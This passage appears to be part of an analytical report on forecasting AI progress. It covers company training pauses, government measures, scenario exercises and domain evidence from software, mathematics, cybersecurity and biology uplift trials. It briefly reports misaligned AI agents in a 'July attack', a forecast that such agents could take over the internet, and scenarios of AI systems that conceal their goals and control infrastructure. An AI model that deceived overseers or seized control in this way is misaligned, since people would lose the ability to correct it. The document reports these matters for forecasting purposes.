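Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches. METR added a preview version to its chart on 8 May, so for a few weeks the model with the highest measured task horizon was not yet generally available. A correct forecast of METR's chart would have differed from a correct forecast of what customers could buy, by about one doubling of the task horizon if the four-month delay is a fair guide.

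Halting the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra meant that the public did not get the model on schedule, though it had no direct effect on what existed inside OpenAI. A forecaster who expected an on-time release would have been wrong, however well they understood the technology. For questions about release dates a few weeks away, a company's decision can easily be the largest source of uncertainty.

When companies restrict access to a model's abilities, outsiders who test only public versions could record falling cyber ability while actual ability is rising. OpenAI ran one test of Astra's ability to exploit software flaws with the access it grants to approved defenders, not with the ordinary product, which refuses many such requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

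Companies also decide how much others may measure. When Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, less evidence about its models was available, although the models had not changed. It later committed to hosting embedded evaluators, which should make more evidence available. These outside specialists have desks, badges and company computers, and can publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company may remove sensitive information, but Amodei has promised not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable (Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026)). Measurement error therefore depends partly on companies' decisions, which is another reason to doubt that the sources of uncertainty are independent.

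The pauses are hard to check. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the November start date before the company moved it. The best evidence that the delay is real may be Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October, which Tech Trenches cites. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The filing does not show how much sooner the next model would otherwise have arrived.

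### What governments have changed

There is little sign that governments have slowed the leading developers. OpenAI told the US administration about its plan to delay Astra, but a White House official told Axios that it did so voluntarily. In its August and September accounts of the pauses, OpenAI gave its own safety framework as the reason and cited no legal requirement.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed in late September, is also voluntary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that the accord advocates measures similar to embedded evaluators. The accord may therefore affect forecasts first by improving the information they are based on, rather than by slowing AI progress.

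Since August 2026, the European Commission has had powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by fining companies or ordering them to withdraw a model from the market. These powers make a model's release in Europe less certain than its development, because a developer would still have a model it was ordered to withdraw. They may also influence how companies train and test models before release, but the pauses of 2026 are not evidence of this.

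Export controls have probably had more effect, though mainly on Chinese developers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the best US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. At four months per doubling, that is 1.5 to 3 doublings. The controls don't explain the whole gap, because money and skills also contribute to it. Copying and theft of models can narrow it, and Amodei wants stronger measures against both. The controls matter much less for forecasts of the best system anywhere than for forecasts of the best Chinese system.

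The United States and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It might help them respond to an accident, but it doesn't limit training. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that neither government wanted a slowdown in September. President Trump rejected the idea, and China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese development.

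Binding limits on AI are still only proposals. Amodei's plan for US legislation would let a regulator ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. UA.News reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people. A law of either kind could affect the pace of AI development much more than the voluntary measures have, but forecasters have no comparable law to help them estimate how much more.

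### How much room competition leaves

Competition is the main reason to think that choices will change little. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower progress, but his only commitment that did not depend on others was to admit evaluators. According to Infobae, he thought competitors would need an exemption from US antitrust law before they could discuss a coordinated slowdown. Investors add to the pressure. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) links their influence to the difference between the 14 days that Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends.

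A simple rule shows how much a single company can do. Suppose the leader pauses for p weeks and its nearest rival is ℓ weeks behind and keeps going at the same speed. The best system in the world then arrives later by

min(p, ℓ) weeks

A six-week pause by the leading developer delays the world's best system by six weeks if the nearest rival is three months behind, but by only two weeks if the rival is two weeks behind. Likewise, if US companies slowed enough to lose two years and Chinese developers did not slow, the delay would be the 6 to 12 months by which China trails. This is why Amodei's plan includes both export controls and negotiation with China. This calculation may understate the effect of a pause, because rivals who copy the leader may also slow down.

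The opposing view is that a few people can change the pace because so few companies are at the front. Alberto thinks two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate progress there, and doubts that others will catch up. If both slowed together, the relevant ℓ would be the distance to the third company. Amodei also expects good practices to spread without formal agreements. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then usually become more interested in it. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman endorsed the September essay and promised to admit evaluators too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that a company that stays in front to set an example also pushes its rivals to race.

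On capability, the record of 2026 fits the competitive view better. The training pauses whose lengths are known lasted weeks, and companies kept releasing new products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. But by the end of November it had also unilaterally delayed a major training run, which it had not promised to do in September. A forecaster who assumed the September position would not change would have been wrong within three months.

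Hindsight also makes the uncertainty look smaller than it was. On 18 August OpenAI's largest run was on hold indefinitely, and the public could not know that it would restart ten days later. Anyone making a forecast that day had to allow for a hold of several months.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Forecasters usually handle such choices with conditional forecasts. They specify a decision precisely, including who makes it and when it takes effect, then forecast the outcome with and without it. Sarma and colleagues recommend this partly because policymakers make little use of ordinary forecasts. A policymaker who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether anything they do would change that chance.

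An overall forecast also requires a probability for each decision. The table uses invented probabilities to forecast the 50% task horizon one year ahead, starting from 40 hours and assuming a doubling every four months.

| Decision | Chance | Doublings in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further delay | 70% | 3 | 320 hours |
| Industry halts for three months | 20% | 2.25 | 190 hours |
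| Industry halts for the whole year | 10% | 0 | 40 hours |

These choices contribute a variance of 0.81 squared doublings, compared with 0.29 from the error in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.90 from the error in its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. These choices could therefore add about as much uncertainty as measurement error to a forecast only one year ahead. But about 80% of their variance comes from the year-long halt. If such a halt is impossible and its 10% probability moves to the case without delay, the variance falls to 0.09. The pauses of 2026 are little evidence of how likely a year-long halt is, so they can't show whether 0.81 or 0.09 is closer to the truth.

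A conditional forecast is also easy to mistake for an estimate of what a decision would cause. Developers tend to pause when their systems turn out to be unexpectedly capable or dangerous, so a pause is itself some evidence of fast progress. Suppose fast years, with four doublings, and slow years, with two, are equally likely. A pause reduces the year's progress by half a doubling and happens in 80% of fast years and 20% of slow ones. Years with a pause then average 3.1 doublings and years without one average 2.4, even though every pause slows progress.

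Policymakers need to know what would happen if a government imposed the same pause regardless of how far AI had progressed. Alternatively, forecasters can compare cases in which AI is equally capable when the decision is made. If a prediction market or survey question is only "what if there is a pause?", even honest answers may combine the effect of the pause with the effect of the AI progress that led to it.

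### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts can also influence the decisions they depend on. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the growing number of components on a chip. The semiconductor industry then used it as a baseline for planning, and companies tried to keep up because they expected their competitors to. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Optimistic AI forecasts can similarly attract money and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment.

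A warning can make the event it predicts less likely. Amodei estimated in September that, within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents as badly misaligned as those in the July attack could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offered this as a reason to slow down. If companies improve their safeguards and no such attack happens, the outcome alone would not show whether people prevented it by acting on the forecast or the forecast was wrong from the start.

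Suppose progress would be four doublings a year if nobody published a forecast, and that each forecast doubling leads governments and companies to remove a quarter of a doubling. A published forecast of four then produces only three. The forecaster can correct for this by solving

F = 4 − 0.25F

which gives 3.2, a forecast that comes true once people react to it. If each forecast doubling instead attracted enough investment to add a quarter of a doubling, the same method would give 5.3. In practice nobody knows the size of the response, or even its direction.

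Forecasters can at least record what they assumed companies and governments would do. Amodei now writes that companies need to slow down, though he considers stopping AI development altogether neither feasible nor desirable. Anyone forecasting the next model's abilities should therefore state whether they assume Anthropic will start pretraining in January, what they assume its competitors will do in the meantime, and whether the forecast concerns the model's existence or its release. Otherwise, when the result arrives, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecaster misjudged the technology or the people developing it.

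## What scenario exercises treat as uncertain

A conditional forecast usually changes one decision at a time, while a scenario exercise changes several things together and describes the futures that result, generally without giving their probabilities. Its designers choose critical uncertainties, which are very important factors that nobody can predict well. They give each factor a few possible values, combine the values and discard combinations that make no sense.

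A simple exercise needs only two uncertainties. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) combines the pace of AI with the development of workers' talent to get four scenarios for 2030. Larger exercises have to narrow down the combinations. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the office, which advises the British government, did so in 2023. It began with five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations. Testing every outcome against every other left 13 coherent combinations, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Because the experts were choosing for variety, the number of scenarios with a given feature doesn't indicate how likely that feature is.

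### The OECD's four trajectories

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sorts its scenarios by the pace of AI progress. The working paper, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses evidence up to October 2025 and interviews with nine experts. The horizons in the table are the task lengths at which AI succeeds half the time.

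| Trajectory | Assumption | Software horizon, mid-2030 | Computer-use horizon, mid-2030 | What AI needs from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Horizons level off at twice their 2025 value | 4 hours | 3 minutes | Detailed prompts, context and review |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 3 hours | Clearly scoped tasks, review of important decisions |
| Continues | Constant doubling time | 24 days | Over a month | High-level direction and limits |
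| Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster | Over a month | Over a month | Very little |

The case for a stall in AI progress is that larger models may be bringing smaller gains. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, cost 15 times as much per unit of output as GPT-4o, yet users of a public comparison site did not prefer it. But it did much better on a range of benchmarks, and a real stall would require five years without a useful new algorithm.

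Progress might slow because each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used about 100 times as much computing power as the last, and only growing investment can pay for such increases. It might not slow, because the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, and the five largest American spenders were expected to invest $736 billion over 2025 and 2026.

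To support the scenario in which progress continues, Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4 by 2030. The training run might draw 6 gigawatts, compared with about 20 for all American data centres at the time of the estimate. The main doubt about this scenario is whether developers can make systems that keep learning after training. Progress could plausibly accelerate because AI already helps to design chips and training algorithms, but trials of coding assistants conflict. One group of trials found that developers completed tasks 26% faster with the assistants, while METR's trial found that experienced developers were about 20% slower.

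Each trajectory also has a historical precedent. Airliners stopped getting faster around 1960, antibiotic discovery slowed after a golden era, computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades, and DNA sequencing got cheaper at an increasing rate. These precedents show that all four trajectories occur, but not how often.

The nine experts mostly expected something between slowing and continuing, though all considered a wide range plausible. Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities.

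The horizon figures quickly became outdated. METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.3 hours, had passed the stalling trajectory's figure for 2030 before the paper came out. If a day means 24 hours of work, which fits METR's trend best, the slowing trajectory reaches 48 hours in mid-2030. The second-hand figure for today's best system is 40 hours. Going from there to the continuing trajectory's 24 days takes 3.8 doublings, which would last until early 2028 at the reported pace, or early 2029 at a doubling every seven months. A stall remains possible, but it would now start from a higher level. The trajectories also describe abilities, such as continual learning, that software tasks barely test.

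The figures became outdated because all four trajectories start from the same measured doubling time and differ only in how it changes afterward. They include structural uncertainty but leave out parameter uncertainty about the current rate. From GPT-5's release in August 2025 to mid-2030, a steady seven-month doubling time gives about 8 doublings, and one that starts at seven months and shortens by 10% with each doubling gives about 17. A steady four-month doubling time gives 14 or 15. Whether the past year counts as "continuing" or "accelerating" therefore depends on the earlier trend used for comparison.

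The trajectories also don't separate scientific uncertainty from human choices. A stall could come from a technical limit, a collapse in investment, public caution or policy. Hobbs and colleagues list causes of all these kinds for a single outcome, so readers can't tell from the width of their range which kind contributes most to it.

### The British scenarios

The Government Office for Science published its current scenarios in June 2026. They rest on six critical uncertainties:

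- capability, including limits on computing power, data and algorithms;
- distribution and model access, or how many companies and countries can build and use the best systems;
- security, which covers both human control of AI and its misuse;
- adoption, including how much autonomy people give AI;
- labour displacement, or whether AI replaces workers or assists them;
- global cooperation.

The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028, and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues until AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and completes work that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, while the United States and China neglect safety in an arms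 race.

The office scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5, where 1 and 5 are the plausible extremes for 2030. The first four scenarios form two pairs, and both scenarios in a pair have the same level of AI capability.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
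| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In the Open Frontier scenario, AI is weaker than in Augmented Growth but displaces more workers, because companies use cheap, freely available models to replace staff. Scenario exercises are good at finding such combinations, which a planner would miss by assuming that slower progress always means less disruption.

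If the four scenarios are treated as equally likely and their scores as measurements, capability accounts for 71% of the variance in adoption but only 20% of the variance in displacement. Neither share is evidence about the world, because different scenarios would give different shares. Most of the 71% comes from the office's general assumption that better AI leads to wider adoption. The office also wanted contrasting futures, so it gave each pair of scenarios very different effects on jobs.

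Scenarios can also reach the same level of capability for different reasons. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both get a capability score of 1, but progress slows in Slow Burn because developers run into limits on computing power, data and model design, and in Open Frontier because geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. The first cause is mainly scientific, while the second results from human choices.

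The office deliberately left new action by the British government out of the scenarios so that officials could test their own policies against them. That makes sense for its readers, but the scenarios therefore cannot show how much British policy contributes to the uncertainty. They include other countries' choices only where the writers put them into a story.

### What changed in three years

The Government Office for Science developed the first edition of its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) in 2023, ahead of that year's AI Safety Summit, and published it in 2025. The year 2030 was about seven years away during development and is now about four years away, so one might expect some of the uncertainties to have disappeared.

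| First edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Capability | Capability, now including constraints |
| Ownership, constraints and access | Distribution and model access |
| Safety | Security |
| Level and distribution of use | Adoption, and labour displacement as a separate uncertainty |
| Geopolitical context | Global cooperation |

The office rewrote all the evidence behind the list but concluded that the original five still captured the main uncertainties. It added only labour displacement, which had been part of the uncertainty about use. Reviewers' comments prompted the changes, and separating the two avoids confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs.

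The possible values changed more than the list of uncertainties did. In the first edition's most pessimistic scenario for the technology, AI Disappoints, capabilities had improved only somewhat since the early 2020s and uptake was mixed. In the 2026 edition, even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than today's, and even the lowest adoption score means widespread use. The office has in effect ruled out a stall, which Hobbs and colleagues still considered plausible four months earlier. It also became more confident that a few large companies will lead until 2030. In the first edition, it had seen more potential for that to change in the longer term.

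The upper end of the range did not come down, and now includes AI that surpasses experts at nearly everything and systems that conceal their goals and control critical infrastructure. Three years of evidence removed some of the slow futures but not the fast ones. Some other differences between the editions reflect editorial policy. The first edition deliberately excluded largely favourable scenarios, and the second added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities.

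### A model with three economic futures

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, quantifies three futures for the American economy, with modest, substantial and extreme change. It too attaches no probabilities to them.

With modest change, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, and AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. With substantial change, GDP is 8.3% higher. With extreme change, it is 32% higher, the economy is growing by 15% a year, and AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. In this scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%.

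In the model, the economy produces output by combining many tasks, and either labour or capital does each one, whichever is cheaper. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so making some of them cheap leaves the rest as a bottleneck. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another, is 0.5. In a simplified version with only labour and equally productive workers, making a share m of tasks free would multiply output by

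1 / (1 − m)²

If a fifth of tasks became free, output would rise by 56%, however good AI was at them.

Korinek and colleagues describe the model as turning paths of AI capability into paths for GDP and employment, but capability alone doesn't explain the difference between 1.6% and 32%. Their scenarios also change how widely people use AI, how much it helps with each task, how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them, and how many new tasks appear for people. Two further settings describe frictions in the labour market.

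A rough approximation of the gain in output is the share of work AI can affect, times the share of that work in which people use it, times the gain per task. The inputs below are invented to match the model's lowest and highest results.

| Inputs | Work affected | Use | Gain per task | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All modest | 20% | 20% | 40% | 1.6% |
| Only the work affected is extreme | 50% | 20% | 40% | 4.0% |
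| Only use is extreme | 20% | 80% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Only the gain per task is extreme | 20% | 20% | 80% | 3.2% |
| All extreme | 50% | 80% | 80% | 32% |

No single input comes close to 32%. Most of the difference comes from the interaction between inputs, and with these numbers, use matters more than the reach of AI. To measure how much capability contributes, someone would have to run the full model with different capabilities while holding the other settings fixed.

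This also explains much of the conflict with the survey of economists, whose median forecast was only 3.3% growth a year even with rapid AI progress. The survey specified only what AI could do, and many respondents expected slow diffusion. The model's extreme scenario already includes fast diffusion, with AI doing almost half of cognitive work by 2030.

Timing accounts for another part of the gap. The 15% is the growth rate reached by 2030, whereas survey respondents forecast average growth from 2025 to 2029. A 32% gain spread evenly over four years is about 7% a year. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027, so the average up to 2029 would be lower still. The rest of the gap is a real disagreement, which neither exercise resolves, about how fast companies can reorganise their work.

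Because the scenarios diverge late, current data are a poor guide to which one is under way. AI has had little measurable effect on the labour market overall, which fits the start of either the modest or the extreme scenario. The model leaves out politics, financial crises and rapid advances in robotics. It also omits some of the feedback between automation and research, so it cannot produce explosive growth, and the 32% figure is not an upper limit.

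### Planning without probabilities

The Government Office for Science defends leaving out probabilities by distinguishing risk from deep uncertainty, in which people don't know the outcomes or even the range of possibilities. It argues that more data and calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty, so a precise-looking percentage could give officials false confidence or lead them to ignore a future rated at 10%. The superforecasters gave low odds to AI milestones that were soon reached, which lends this argument some support.

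Officials can still choose between plans. They can stress-test each plan by working out how it performs in every scenario. They can also backcast, which means starting from a future they want and working backwards to the steps that would lead there. If no plan is best in every scenario, they can compare regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the scenario that occurs. The table uses invented costs, in billions of pounds, for a programme to retrain workers.

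| Plan | Cost if disruption is mild | Cost if disruption is severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Start small, with the option to expand | 2 | 15 | 5 |
| Start a large programme now | 8 | 10 | 8 |

Starting small has the lowest maximum regret. It is not the best plan in either scenario, but it is never far from the best.

A forecaster can object that this only hides the probabilities. Someone judged severe disruption plausible enough to include, and without that scenario, doing nothing would come out as the best option. Readers will also assign their own probabilities, perhaps by treating every scenario as equally likely. And a set of scenarios that covers almost everything is very unlikely to be wrong, so its authors learn little from what happens. *AI 2027* gave specific dates and numbers, so its authors could later grade it.

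The claim that more data cannot help also looks too strong for forecasts a few years ahead. New measurements surpassed one of the OECD's horizon figures for 2030 within months. The argument for deep uncertainty is stronger for 2040, when the possible outcomes are harder to list.

Scenarios and probability forecasts can be used together, as Bengio and colleagues did with the OECD's scenarios and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. A planner can also work out which probabilities would change the decision. In the retraining example, doing nothing has the lowest expected cost if the chance of severe disruption is below about 7%, and the large programme has the lowest if it is above about 55%. Starting small is best anywhere in between, so officials don't need to agree on a figure within that range. But an official who starts small to minimise regret is acting as if the chance is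 in that range, even if nobody has written down a probability.

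## Whether the ordering holds across domains

AI progresses unevenly across domains, though scenario writers often choose one level of AI capability for a whole economy. Programs surpassed the best human players at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). If these milestones can be two decades apart even among board and card games, the largest source of forecast error may also differ between software, biology and employment.

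### Software

METR used nine existing benchmarks to estimate task horizons outside its own suite. In mid-2025, horizons for programming, mathematics contests and science questions ranged from about 50 to over 200 minutes, and they doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. That gap equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years of progress if each doubling takes four months.

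These estimates are rougher than METR's usual ones. For some benchmarks METR had only each model's total score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It therefore assumed the same slope as in its own suite, where doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. If a model's success rate on tasks of one length rises from 50% to 80%, its odds of success quadruple. With METR's slope, this means the horizon has doubled 2.3 times. If doubling the length tripled the odds of failure, the horizon would have doubled only 1.3 times. A wrong slope therefore distorts the estimated rate of progress as well as the estimate of the current horizon. METR found this problem on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where the approximation made growth look too fast.

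In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra explains her median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026. When she made it, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by the end of the year. She added a few hours because progress might have sped up, but a month later she already thought her software forecasts were "much too conservative". If the best system now has a horizon of 40 hours, her forecast was 0.74 doublings too low. METR's measurement error for recent leading models has a standard deviation of 0.54 to 0.95 doublings, so the forecasting and measurement errors are about equally large for this year-ahead forecast.

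The rate of progress matters more in the medium term. Within two years, a change in that rate put the 2025 forecast of a one-month horizon outside its 80% interval. Long-term forecasts depend on whether AI research done by AI compounds and on what companies and governments allow, and nobody has measured either.

The general trend also doesn't always show which system is best at software. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits the Epoch Capabilities Index by subject. Astra leads the overall index with 166 and the mathematics version with 170, but it scores 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. If Naam's rule of five points per doubling also holds for the software version, that three-point gap is 0.6 doublings, or more than two months of progress.

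### Mathematics

Scores on Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. The table also gives the odds of success because, under a logistic curve, equal steps in ability multiply the odds by the same factor.

| Model | Problem set | Score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 0.15 |
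| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026 | Original | 31% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | About 75% | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Corrected | 88% | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% | 41 |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the GPT-5 Pro score, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* gives those for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. The fifth score comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the next two come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI reported the last score, which its *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98% and Vellum gives unrounded.

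With 43 to 48 problems, the standard error is at most 7.6 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain a rise of this size. The expected ordering therefore does not hold in mathematics, where the rate of progress was the largest source of uncertainty even within a year.

Measurement affected whether progress appeared to accelerate. The odds doubled about every 1.9 months up to January 2026 and every 1.2 months afterwards, but the September score comes from the version that Epoch AI corrected in June. If Tier 4 had the same 42% share of errors as FrontierMath overall and no model could score on a faulty problem, the January score of 31% would be equivalent to 53% on sound problems, and the doubling times would be 1.7 and 1.5 months. The second assumption is extreme, since many errors would not make a problem unsolvable. Still, a forecaster who combined scores from the original and corrected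 versions could mistake the correction for faster progress.

After the September release, GPT-6 Astra solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). With scores near the maximum, the test can show little about further progress. If a model fails one of 43 problems, its true success rate could be anywhere from 88% to 99.9%. The problems a model solves also vary between runs. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in each of two runs but solved partly different problems, for a combined score of 17%.

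Forecasters can turn to problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. They gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem and required proofs that the program Lean could check. Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. A model that scores close to 100% on very hard problems with known answers can therefore still score close to zero on open ones.

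The new benchmark also has a measurement problem, this time at the low end of the scale. Two successes in 68 fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. The score also depends on how much money the tester spends and whether a mathematician may help. Epoch AI records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%) by 29 October, but this count includes solutions found without AI, and there was no common limit on attempts or cost.

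News of AI proofs does not show how often attempts succeed, because companies announce successes and seldom disclose failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Ten published proofs could come from twelve attempts or from a thousand, which would imply very different chances of solving the next problem.

A computer can check a proof, but people have to judge whether the result matters. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another collection of open problems, for which mathematicians rate how significant a solution would be. Long-term forecasts of AI mathematics therefore depend increasingly on which results people consider important, and this is partly definition uncertainty. Medium-term forecasts still depend mainly on the rate of progress, which the full benchmark no longer measures.

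### Cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. AISI does not yet know whether they represent a single jump or a new, faster trend.

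The revision was larger than the trend's apparent uncertainty. Leaving out any one model changes the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which gives 2.4 to 2.9 doublings over a year. The November estimate gives 1.5, so three months of new evidence changed the one-year forecast by about one doubling, twice the width of the February range. Removing models one at a time tests whether the trend depends on a single result, not whether the next models will follow it.

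Measurement also limits near-term forecasts, because AISI has few tasks left that are hard enough for the latest models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, so that results stay comparable and models still fail some tasks. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do, and the upper bounds of the latest estimates are very uncertain.

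METR's software data gives some outside support to AISI's findings. AISI uses it to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The two organisations use different tasks but test many of the same developers' models, so their agreement is better evidence about recent progress than about future progress.

Over several years, the outcome also depends on defenders, who can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. AISI's results provide little evidence of how AI would perform against well-defended systems. Access matters even over a few months, because companies that reserve their strongest cyber functions for approved users limit what the public can do.

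### Biology

Tests on a computer and tests in a laboratory have given quite different results on how much AI helps novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that, among novices working entirely on a computer, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory that randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone for eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

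There were too few successes for the main result to be conclusive. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five laboratory tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In doublings, the estimate is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.47, only about one standard deviation above no effect. People with AI got further through the steps of most tasks, which suggests some benefit that the final success rates did not capture.

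The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. By a standard calculation, raising that chance to 80% would require about 400 people in each group, or roughly five times as many participants as the trial had. Testing an AI system on another thousand mathematics problems is much cheaper than training hundreds of people in a laboratory for two months.

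#### Forecasts of the trial

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result. The median forecasts were 12% success without AI and 27% with it. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, four or fewer of 77 people would succeed in only about one in a million trials, so this forecast was clearly too high.

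The trial is much weaker evidence against the forecasters' view of AI's relative effect. The two median forecasts imply that AI makes success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's interval. The forecasters overestimated how many beginners would succeed with AI, but they may not have been far wrong about how much AI helps.

After learning the result, they expected success with AI to reach 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. With 77 people, that means about five successes in 2026 and eight in 2030, compared with four in 2025. A trial of the same size could not reliably distinguish these outcomes, so measurement error would remain the main problem for forecasts made almost five years ahead.

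#### Why beginners failed

Why beginners fail matters for forecasting, because each new model could help if the problem is bad advice from the AI, but better models may change little if beginners lack practical skill.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) re-examines one of the tasks using transcripts and notebooks. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested a large practical barrier. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, only 29 people used a combination and method in their last attempt that could have worked. By that count, the success rate at the practical stage was 41%, not 21%.

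They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. This is a good reason to expect newer models to help more, but it does not show how much more. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so correct advice might not have raised everyone else's success rate to 41%.

Other evidence suggests that AI is more helpful. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure, and that AISI's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first finding doesn't contradict the trial, since a person can write a sound plan and still fail to carry it out. The second may contradict it, but the trial used mid-2025 models, and one of its authors,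 writing for METR (2026), describes it as a snapshot of that period.

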